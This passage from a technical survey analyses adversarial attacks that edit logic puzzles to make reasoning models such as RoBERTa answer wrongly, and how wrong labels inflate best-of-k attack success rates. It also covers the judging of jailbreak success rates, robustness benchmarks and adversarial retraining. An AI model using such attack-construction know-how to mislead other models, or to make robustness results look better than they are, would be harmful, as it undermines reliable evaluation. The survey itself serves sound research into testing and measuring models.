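| Label right | Correct answer, probability (1 − e)(1 − q) | Real success, probability (1 − e)q |
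| Label wrong | Spurious success, probability e(1 − q) | Hidden failure, probability eq |

When both the label and the victim are wrong, they agree, so the scoring misses the victim's mistake. The counted successes are the other two cases in which one of them is wrong, and the spurious share is

e(1 − q) / [e(1 − q) + (1 − e)q].

If 2% of labels are wrong and the victim errs on 5% of inputs, 28% of the counted successes are spurious. If the victim errs on only 0.5% of inputs, the spurious share rises to 80% with the same label error rate. The share is half when the two error rates are equal.

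Wrong labels also make the differences between models look smaller. In this example, the second victim makes a tenth as many mistakes as the first, but the reported success rates of 6.8% and 2.5% make it appear to make more than a third as many.

Ordinary benchmarks show this effect without any attack. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) rechecked samples from 15 older benchmarks on which leading models already scored highly. On most of them, wrong labels or badly written questions caused more than half of the models' apparent failures. For instance, one mathematics question mentioned ten cattle stalls and then twenty.

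### How extra attempts collect wrong labels

Repeated attempts make label errors a bigger problem when the victim is strong on some inputs and weak on others. Suppose 1% of labels are wrong, independently across attempts, and the tester stops at the first counted success. The victim errs 30% of the time on half of the puzzles and never on the other half.

Each attempt on a weak puzzle has a 30.4% chance of counting as a success, and only 2.3% of those successes are spurious. The chance is 1% per attempt on a strong puzzle, where the victim never errs, so every success is spurious. After 16 attempts, nearly all the weak puzzles have already counted as successes and cannot count again, while more strong puzzles continue to be counted as spurious successes. By 100 attempts, 63% of the strong puzzles count as successful attacks.

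| Attempts (k) | Reported ASR | ASR with correct labels | Spurious share, first success kept | Spurious share, highest loss kept (extreme case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7% | 15.0% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 40.2% | 38.0% | 7% | 8% |
| 16 | 57.3% | 49.8% | 15% | 22% |
| 100 | 81.7% | 50.0% | 40% | 70% |

With correct labels, the success rate could never exceed 50%, but the reported rate passes that limit and keeps rising towards 100%. Almost all the growth after 16 attempts comes from bad labels, though someone who saw only the reported rates might conclude that the attacker was gradually finding rarer weaknesses.

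The last column is for a tester who makes all k attempts and keeps the one with the highest loss, as LAVA does. This favours wrong labels if the victim is confident when it is right. A victim that gives the true answer a probability of 0.999 gives a wrong gold label only 0.001, for a loss of 6.9. A real mistake may have a much lower loss, such as 1.2 when the victim gives the correct label a probability of 0.3, so the tester would keep the spurious success. The column assumes that every spurious success has a higher loss than every real one. Victims can also be confidently wrong, so the true share would usually be between the last two columns.

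Stopping at the first success keeps the spurious share of successes on weak puzzles at 2.3%, however many attempts the tester allows. Keeping the attempt with the highest loss instead lets that share grow, and in the extreme case, enough attempts would replace every real success with a spurious one.

Iyengar derives a general formula for choosing the candidate with the top score instead of any candidate that passes. Success depends on how often candidates at the top of the scale are correct, which can be more or less often than for passing candidates overall. In one of his tests, selection by top score gave correct answers to 86–93% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for selection by language-model judges. On a set of science questions, the same scoring system reached about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge call. In an attack, a high loss may likewise indicate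 either a serious error by the victim or a bad label, and the tester has to check which.

The table also depends on label errors being independent across attempts. If instead 1% of puzzles have a wrong label on every attempt and the rest never do, the spurious share falls from 5% at one attempt to 2% at 16. The mislabeled strong puzzles all count as successes on the first attempt, while real successes on the weak puzzles accumulate with more attempts.

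Different sources of error therefore call for different precautions. A language model that writes new English for every version can make a new mistake each time, so its errors accumulate with k. A wrong formula in the original dataset affects every attempt in the same way, unless an edit removes it or makes it matter for the first time. Such errors depend less on k, but they can be common. FOLIO's original formulas, for example, would make roughly 10% to 26% of solver labels wrong. A faulty template falls in between, because it affects every attempt that uses it and no others.

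If every label is correct, the spurious share is zero for any k and either selection rule. This is the main advantage of computing the labels with a solver. LAVA's attacker can make any number of attempts without gaining anything from old labels. But a mismatch between the English and the logic still counts toward e. LGMT's audit found that only roughly 1.4% of failures were false reports, but that rate applies to single rewrites and could rise if the attacker kept the best of many.

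### Resampling programs until they pass the tests

The same problem arises when people use repeated sampling to find a model's correct answers rather than its wrong ones. A programmer can sample programs from a weak model until one passes a set of unit tests, which check the program's output on particular inputs. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how often passing programs are wrong.

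One study used the original unit tests from two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, to accept or reject programs, then ran the accepted programs on much larger sets of tests for the same tasks. A program that passed the original tests but failed the larger set was a false positive. In one case, the task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

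Stroebl and colleagues found that false positives became more common as the number of attempts increased. This happens even though the model does not remember its earlier attempts, because the tasks are mostly either easy or hard. The model tends to write a passing program for an easy task within a few attempts, so later attempts go mainly to hard tasks, where wrong programs are more common.

Their mathematical model shows how quickly this happens. For the language model Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they treat 58% of tasks as easy, where 87% of programs are correct, and 42% as hard, where 13% are correct. In the mathematical model, the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. Working through the attempts in order gives these figures.

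| Attempt | Share of remaining tasks that are hard | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 16% |
| Second | 83% | 42% |
| Third | 97% | 58% |

More attempts can therefore do harm even if computing time is free. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false positive a penalty. When the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in their main comparison. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero. They also found that some weak models could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many programs they wrote, because too many of their passing programs were wrong.

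Best-of-k attacks closely parallel repeated attempts at programming tasks. An attack that counts as a success corresponds to a program that passes, and a spurious success to a false positive. Puzzles that the victim reliably solves correspond to hard programming tasks. In both cases, the real successes come early, and later attempts go to inputs where most apparent successes are mistakes.

Adding unit tests catches more wrong programs but rarely proves that a program is right. Proof checkers accept only valid proofs, so Stroebl and colleagues exempt them from the limit that verifier errors place on resampling. A symbolic solver can in principle also label attacks without error, which would remove the same limit, if the text of each attack matches the logic given to the solver.

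A stronger victim model makes fewer real mistakes, so a larger share of the counted successes are spurious. This is also the reverse of code generation, where a stronger model writes more correct programs, so a smaller share of the programs that pass are wrong.

Someone who uses a program as soon as it passes is exposed to any hidden bug, which is a reason to limit the number of attempts. A tester can use a large k, provided that somebody checks the selected attacks before the success rate is published.

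### Checking a best-of-k result

A tester who records all the attempts can report the whole curve, not just its endpoint. If c of n attempts on a puzzle succeed, an unbiased estimate of the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A puzzle with 4 successes in 16 attempts counts as 25% at k = 1, 73% at k = 4 and 100% at k = 16. Averaging over puzzles gives every point up to k = 16 without further queries. This requires a record of every attempt, because the selected version alone does not show how many others succeeded.

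Feng and colleagues extend the curve by fitting a beta distribution. Using 100 attempts per prompt, their method predicted jailbreak success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. It predicts the rate of successes as labeled by the judge, so its predictions would also include the effect of the judge's errors. If a curve is still rising at high k, the late successes are the first to examine, because they could come from rare weaknesses or from occasional label errors.

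The audit should cover the selected attacks separately from a random sample of all attempts. In the mixed example, 1% of labels in a random sample would be wrong, but at least 40% of the attacks selected after 100 attempts would be spurious. If an audit of 100 randomly chosen successes finds no bad labels, the true share of bad labels among the successes is probably below 3%.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, shows why selected items need this attention. Its makers kept only questions that leading models had failed to answer, a filter that also favours questions with wrong reference answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions from the exam had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. *HLE-Verified* (2026) is a corrected version of the exam, built to measure how much such flaws distort models'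 scores.

Having several models vote on each label is a weaker check than it appears, because they often make the same mistakes. When Iyengar tested eight language-model judges on mathematics problems, at least six of them accepted a third of the wrong answers. Using nine judge calls instead of one multiplied the acceptance rate of correct answers by 1.026 and that of wrong answers by 1.052, so voting slightly increased the proportion of wrong answers among those accepted. On science questions, however, voting reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. A tester therefore has to measure the effect of voting on the task in question.

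Another option is to require more than one success per puzzle. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) recommends this after comparing automated judges of jailbreaks with 6,642 human labels. In one comparison, a best-of-N attack had the highest reported success rate of the methods tested, but the lowest after correction for the judge's false positives. In the mixed example above, requiring two successes in 16 attempts would reduce the share of strong puzzles wrongly counted as broken from 14.9% to 1.1%, while still catching 97.6% of the weak ones. The requirement works only if label errors are independent, since a puzzle with the same wrong label on every attempt would easily meet it. It also discards some real but rare weaknesses.

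Even with perfect labels, a selected attack may have succeeded by chance, because many language models can give different answers to the same text. If such a model makes a random mistake on 2% of attempts, regardless of the edit, 16 attempts will produce at least one success on 28% of puzzles. Testing the model again on the selected version would reveal this, because the model would usually answer correctly. RoBERTa-large gives the same answer every time, so random mistakes of this kind do not explain LAVA's result.

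For a victim like that, a fresh model is a better test. The transfer rates of 80% to 84% that Gaskell and colleagues report come from attacks made with one attempt per puzzle. Best-of-16 attacks might transfer less well, because choosing the version with the highest loss favours those that exploit weaknesses specific to one victim. Transfer cannot confirm that a label is correct, because attacks that succeed only because of a wrong label also transfer. If a much stronger model confidently gives the same "wrong" answer as the original victim, the tester should check the label before counting the attack as evidence of a shared weakness.

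## What the attacks show about models, and training on them

When the label is secure, a successful attack exposes a real mistake by the victim model, though the cause may still be unclear. Gaskell and colleagues read through LAVA's successful attacks and describe two recurring failures caused by the edits, and some trouble with general rules that the edits could not have caused. They give no counts, so we can't tell how much of LAVA's 28.6% success rate each failure explains.

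### Failures that the edits brought about

Victim models often answer "true" when the query appears among the conditions of a rule. For example, "Dave is big" is only a condition in "If Fiona is round and Dave is big then Erin is big", so the rule does not establish that he is big. EquivSub creates sentences like this.

Victims also tend to miss it when a fact that a long proof depends on is deleted. In the puzzle about Erin, a victim with this weakness would still answer "true" to "Erin is green" after "Erin is round" is deleted. Gaskell and colleagues suggest that the model searches backwards from the query, from green to kind to round, and stops before checking that the chain ends in a fact.

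The model might instead answer "true" whenever the context contains enough words related to the query, without searching at all, which would produce the same errors. Deleting different sentences from the same proof could help distinguish these explanations. A model with a short backward search should usually detect that "Kind people are green" is missing, because that rule is next to the query, and should miss deletions further back. For a model that relies on related words, the position of the missing sentence should matter much less. Gaskell and colleagues do not report results by the position of the deleted sentence.

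The printed attack on Dave combines both failures. The query, "Dave is big", is a condition in the new rule about Erin, and the attacker deleted "Charlie is furry", a fact that the remaining proof needed. Changing that condition to "Dave is blue" would not affect the correct answer. If the victim then switched to "false", its original mistake would have depended on seeing the query in that rule.

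### Rules about "someone"

Gaskell and colleagues also noticed that victim models struggle with quantified rules, which apply to anyone instead of a named person. The difficulty is in tracking which person each word refers to. In "if someone is happy then they like John", the happy person is the one who likes John, but in "if someone is happy then Anne likes John", the happy person may not be Anne. Rules that mix names with "someone" cause further errors. In "if Anne likes John and someone is happy then they like Beth", a model might take "they" to mean Anne or John instead of the happy person.

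LAVA cannot write quantified rules, so these rules were already in the original puzzles. RoBERTa-large got nearly every unaltered puzzle right, so it usually handled them correctly. When it fails on an edited puzzle that contains such a rule, the cause could be the rule, the edit or the two together. Gaskell and colleagues propose letting a future attacker write new rules, which would allow a direct test.

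### Success by length of proof

LAVA succeeds more often on puzzles whose original query has a longer proof.

| Proof length | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 19.3% |
| 2 | 30.0% |
| 3 or more | 47.4% |

A length of zero means the query matches no fact and no rule's conclusion. An example is "Erin is cold" in a context with no way of showing that anyone is cold. None of LAVA's edits can add a sentence that would make this statement follow, so it stays false and its negation stays true.

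Even when the answer is fixed, an attack could succeed by confusing the victim. None did, even though about 4,000 of the test puzzles have proofs of length zero. This doesn't show that unfamiliar text does little harm, because a model could get all these puzzles right with a simple shortcut, such as treating any statement that no sentence supports as false. The shortcut would work however strange the rest of the context looked.

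The victim may be worse at long proofs, which would explain the rise from 19.3% to 47.4%, but long proofs also give the attacker more chances, since removing any necessary sentence breaks the proof. Suppose an attacker deletes three sentences at random from an 18-sentence puzzle whose query has only one proof. It breaks a one-sentence proof 17% of the time, a two-sentence proof 31% of the time and a three-sentence proof 44% of the time. A victim that overlooked the same share of broken proofs at every length would then show a steep rise much like LAVA's. To separate the two effects, a tester could compare the victim's error rates across proof lengths, counting only the attacks that broke the proof.

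### From a wrong answer to a verdict on reasoning

A wrong answer shows that the victim failed on one puzzle. Concluding that it does not reason takes four more assumptions:

1. The gold label is correct for the edited text.
2. The edited puzzle belongs to the task that the victim learned.
3. A model that applied the rules step by step would have answered correctly.
4. The errors reflect how the model usually works.

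LAVA's templates and solver make the labels reliable in nearly all cases, but it is much less certain that the edited puzzles still belong to the task, because EquivSub's rules have an unusual form. The attacks may therefore reveal a narrow training set more than a failure to reason.

The caps on edits do not show which of the two explanations is right. They limit how many sentences change, not how strange the new ones are, and more edits would cause more errors under either explanation. Random selection is more informative because it changed about as much text but succeeded far less often, so the amount of change cannot explain LAVA's success. The trained attacker may have learned which edits break the victim's reasoning, or which ones look least like the training data.

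Stronger evidence comes from the version of LAVA without EquivSub, which can only delete sentences and negate the query. The result is a shorter puzzle in which every sentence of the context has a familiar form. This attacker still succeeded 10.9% of the time, about 15 times the victim's error rate on unaltered puzzles. Odd new rules cannot explain those errors. The edited puzzles may still be unusual, because queries that fail only because a single fact is missing may be rarer in the training data.

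Transfer between models also does not show whether an attack exposes a flaw in reasoning or a gap in training, because victim models trained on the same puzzles could share either one.

Errors alone do not rule out reasoning, since someone who reasons can still misread a sentence or lose track of a long chain of inference. RoBERTa-large also answered 71.4% of LAVA's attacked puzzles correctly, and Gaskell and colleagues think shortcuts play only a minor role because the model would otherwise fail more often. The results support the narrower conclusion that the model does not consistently follow the procedure that defines the labels and is especially unreliable when a proof lacks one necessary fact.

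### Edits that change the answer and edits that keep it

RobustLR, the set of logically edited puzzles from Sanyal and colleagues, tests whether models respond to small changes in logic. It does not use a learned attacker. Each puzzle's answer is "true", "false" or "unknown", and the rule behind each edit determines the new label in advance.

RobustLR includes contrast sets, in which small edits often change the answer. Suppose Charlie is tall, and Erin is kind if Charlie is tall. Then "Erin is kind" is true. If the rule instead requires Charlie to be tall and round, the answer becomes "unknown". Adding the fact that Charlie is round makes it "true" again, and changing the rule's conclusion to "Erin is not kind" then makes it "false". Other edits replace "and" with "or".

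The other part rewrites rules in equivalent forms, which keeps the answer the same. These rewrites include taking a rule's contrapositive and merging rules, such as turning "if p then q" and "if p then r" into "if p then q and r".

Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned several models on puzzles containing "and", "or" and "not", then tested them on both parts. Three computer science graduate students also answered a sample. The scores are weighted F1, which accounts for how common each answer is and equals 1 when every answer is correct.

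| | Ordinary test puzzles | Contrast sets | Equivalent rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| T5-Large | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| T5-3B | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| T5-11B | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| People | – | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The models score close to people on the rewrites but far below them on the contrast sets. A model that repeated its original answer regardless of the edits would show the same pattern, because that answer stays correct after a rewrite but is often wrong after a contrast edit. The high scores on rewrites are therefore weak evidence that the models understand logical equivalence. The low contrast scores are consistent with LAVA's finding that attacked models often fail to detect when a conclusion is no longer supported.

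The "unknown" answer explains much of the low scores. When Sanyal and colleagues removed every "unknown" puzzle from training and testing, RoBERTa-large's contrast score rose from 0.47 to 0.83. Part of that rise would have happened anyway, because choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among three. They had also balanced "true" and "false" within each training context, which removed one possible shortcut, but the model still scored well below its near-perfect result on ordinary puzzles. Unfamiliar logical words cannot explain the low scores, since the training puzzles included all three operators.

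Both the students and the models had the most trouble with negation. It is unclear how badly RoBERTa-large handles contrapositives, because Sanyal and colleagues report scores of both 0.79 and 0.40 for what appears to be the same test. The students scored 0.81.

### Noise and counterfactual premises

*Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo, 2025) tests general-purpose language models that had no special training on logic puzzles. It uses 520 questions from LogicBench, a dataset that covers nine rules of inference in everyday language, and tries two kinds of edit.

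The first kind adds irrelevant sentences, which should not affect the answer. The sentences came from Wikipedia, another logic dataset or a list of truisms such as "True is not false". The second kind negates part of a premise so that it contradicts common knowledge, for example by stating that all men are immortal. The negation is meant to reverse the answer, and tests whether a model relies on the text or on common knowledge.

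Seven models from 2024 answered the questions directly, after reasoning step by step, or by translating the text into logic for a theorem prover. The irrelevant sentences hardly affected the first two methods, whose average accuracy stayed at 73% to 74%, but lowered the accuracy of the translation method by 4 to 11 percentage points. Much of that loss came from badly formed formulas, because Hoppe and colleagues replaced the answer with a random guess whenever the prover could not read the translation. Models often tried to translate the irrelevant sentences into logic too. Sending error messages back to the model reduced badly formed formulas but did not consistently raise accuracy.

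Counterfactual premises lowered average accuracy by 12 to 13 points across the methods. GPT-4o mini, the strongest model, scored between 63% and 68%. Hoppe and colleagues suggest that models may be unable to disregard prior knowledge, or may have memorised the original answers.

The two sets of questions also differ in their balance of answers. The correct answer is "false" for 340 of the 520 original questions, but for only half of the 160 counterfactual ones. A program that always answered "false" would score 65% on the original set and 50% on the counterfactual one, a 15-point drop unrelated to common knowledge. A model with a milder preference for "false" would also lose some accuracy. Comparing the same 160 questions before and after the edit, with equal numbers of each answer both times, would remove this problem.

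No solver checked the reversed labels, and negating a premise does not always reverse an answer. Suppose the premises are "if p then q", "if r then s" and "p or r", so that "q or s" must be true. Changing the first premise to "if p then not q" leaves "q or s" unsettled, because s could be true or false. If the query stays the same, the label "false" is right only if it means "does not follow". A solver that can answer "true", "false" or "unknown" would return "unknown".

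### Reasoning models in 2026

Newer models do far better on logic puzzles of this general kind. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 2,880 problems of controlled difficulty. Each is 5 to 20 steps deep and has up to 20 distractors, which are extra rules that share terms with the problem but do not affect the answer. The way each problem is built determines whether its label is "true", "false" or "unknown".

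A language model then turns the formulas into English about food, animals, a university or mathematics. The same model translates the English back into logic, and the theorem prover Vampire checks whether the label is still correct. If it isn't, the system tries again. The table shows accuracy for five of the eight configurations that Zheng and colleagues tested.

| Model | All problems | No distractors | 20 distractors | Problems labeled "false" |
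|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.0% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 97.4% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 93.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.0% | 85.9% | 76.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.5% | 76.7% | 50.4% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 60.3% | 68.1% | 54.7% | 11.9% |

Distractors barely affected the two strongest models but lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 26 points. GPT-5.4 did far better when it reasoned before answering, especially on false statements. With reasoning off, it called 88% of them "unknown". Zheng and colleagues attribute such errors to a tendency to work forwards from the premises. That can lead directly to a true conclusion, but to reject a false one, a model has to find a contradiction.

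Some of the remaining errors may be faults in the labels. One problem has the premise that every natural number is a multiple of 2 and the conclusion that no natural number is a Mersenne number. The label is "unknown", because nothing in the formulas connects the two properties. DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning on, answered "true" because Mersenne numbers, which have the form 2ⁿ − 1, are odd. Zheng and colleagues count this as an error caused by outside knowledge. But the meaning of "Mersenne number" is arguably part of the English text, just as a reader may take "smart" to mean "intelligent". Translating the text back into logic would not reveal the problem, because the new formulas could also leave the two properties unconnected.

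Labels like this matter most for the best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 28 mistakes, about 21 of them on problems labeled "unknown", where outside knowledge is most likely to suggest a definite answer. Finding out how many of those 21 are real mistakes would require reading the problems.

QMFOL measures performance on typical problems, since no attacker searches for ones a model is likely to get wrong. A model with high accuracy on it could still fail often against a learned attack. Other tests from 2026 edit existing problems. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) describes changes that should not affect the answer, such as reordering clauses, adding filler and renaming terms. Recent models were inconsistent on LGMT's rewrites and, without tools, missed most of HyperLogic's hardest problems.

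### Retraining the victims on LAVA's attacks

Adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks that fooled it, is a common way to try to make the model more robust. Gaskell and colleagues first trained a victim model on the original puzzles, then trained an attacker against it. They used the attacker to make altered puzzles, added these to the original data with the solver's labels, and continued training the victim on the combined set.

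| Victim | Attacked puzzles, before | Attacked puzzles, after | Original puzzles, before | Original puzzles, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 71.4% | 96.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 69.9% | 94.9% | 97.9% | 98.6% |
| Distil-RoBERTa | 47.5% | 85.4% | 75.7% | 89.1% |

After training on the attacks, every victim model was more accurate on both kinds of puzzle. Distil-RoBERTa gained the most, and its error rate on the original puzzles fell by more than half, from 24.3% to 10.9%. The two larger models had little room for improvement on the original puzzles.

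It is harder to tell how much more robust the victim models became. Gaskell and colleagues use the same name for the attacked data in training and in testing, and do not describe a separate set of attacks for testing. They say that all their results are for RuleTaker's test puzzles, and RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the attacked data before retraining is exactly 100% minus LAVA's success rate on those puzzles. The attacks used for scoring therefore seem to come from the test set. If the victim models also trained on these attacks, some of the improvement could be memorisation.

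Gaskell and colleagues also do not report training a new attacker against the retrained victims. The old attacker learned the old victim's weaknesses, so the 96.9% shows that retraining largely fixed those weaknesses. A new attacker might find others, so without that test and held-out attacks, the result does not establish general robustness.

Training a second victim on the same number of randomly edited puzzles, also with solver labels, would help identify the cause of the gains. If it improved as much, the benefit would come from familiarity with edited text or from the extra data, and learned attacks would add nothing. Training a new attacker against this second victim would also test the rival explanation for LAVA's success, because EquivSub's odd rules would no longer be unfamiliar. Any attacks that still worked would be better evidence of faulty reasoning.

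### Training on verified programs

Later systems use formal checks throughout training, instead of adding checked examples at the end. VHG did this by verifying the answers to integrals. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to computer programs. One model proposes a formal specification, which defines the inputs a program may receive and the conditions its output must satisfy. Another model writes a program in Rust, along with the proof steps needed to show that it meets the specification. A verifier called Verus accepts or rejects the result, and the second model trains only on accepted programs.

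The proposing model also gets feedback on how hard its earlier problems were. The second model tries each problem ten times, and the problem is rated easy, medium, hard or impossible based on the share of attempts accepted. The proposing model is then shown examples from each group and asked to write a new problem at a chosen level.

Wilf and colleagues started from one set of problems and tested the trained 3-billion-parameter model on two other sets. The table gives the share of problems solved on the first attempt.

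| Training | MBPP-Verified | HumanEval-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems only, verified solutions | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Original and proposed problems, verified solutions | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| Original and proposed problems, unverified solutions | 11.3% | 7.8% |

Training on the proposed problems without verification barely helped on one test and hurt performance on the other. This is more direct evidence for the value of formal checks in training than anything in the LAVA experiments, because those did not retrain a victim on the old labels. However, the skill transferred only to other sets of verified Rust problems, and the two tests have just 78 and 85 problems. The specifications are already formal, so the results don't show whether the method would help with reasoning over English text.

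### Training on puzzles with one broken link

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) trains models on English logic puzzles and tests them on other subjects. Each puzzle gives a list of facts and rules and four statements, exactly one of which follows from the list. A program builds a full proof for all four, then breaks three of the proofs by deleting a necessary sentence from each or, in some versions, reversing part of that sentence. The model has to notice when a single step is missing, which the models LAVA attacked often failed to do. The puzzles use invented words in place of ordinary attributes, so knowledge of the world doesn't help.

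The labels come from the way the program builds the puzzles. Wang and colleagues used Z3 to check 1,000 puzzles from each configuration, testing that the marked statement followed and the other three did not. Every puzzle passed, so the true error rate in any one configuration is probably below about 0.3%.

Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was trained on five versions of the puzzles by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The simplest version uses only "if ... then" rules about named people, and the others add "and", "not", "or" and finally rules that apply to anyone. Deeper proofs took more training, and the amount grew faster with depth in the richer versions. Doubling the depth roughly doubled the training needed in the simplest version and multiplied it by about six in the richest.

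Training on the richer puzzles also improved performance more on other tasks. Across eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, the model's average score rose from 49.4% to 60.1% after training on the richest version, and to about 52% after training on the simplest. Part of that gap comes from longer training, but the richest version still led to higher scores when the number of training steps was the same.

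The training method mattered as much as the training data. In a comparison at depth 8, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model to imitate proofs that Z3 had verified.

| Training | New puzzles from the same generator | Average of eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 49.4% |
| Imitating verified proofs | 97.3% | 24.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, random rewards | 32.2% | 48.1% |
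| Reinforcement learning, rewards for correct answers | 90.3% | 55.7% |

The model that imitated proofs did best on new logic puzzles, but its average score on everything else fell by half. Wang and colleagues attribute this to specialisation and the loss of general skills. The result is a reason for caution about LAVA's 96.9%, because a high score, even on held-out puzzles, shows only that a model has learned what one generator produces.

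Proof depth also remained a limit. Models trained with reinforcement learning could solve puzzles somewhat deeper than any they had seen, but at three times their training depth, even those trained on the deepest proofs did only about as well as guessing.

These models write out their reasoning, so it can be checked. This is impossible with LAVA's victims, which output only a true-or-false score. Wang and colleagues used a program to extract the statements the model made on its way to correct answers, and a theorem prover to test each one. Of roughly 89,000 statements, 94.6% followed from the premises. Earlier statements supported the final answer in 89.4% of cases, so the program found no complete argument for about one correct answer in ten.
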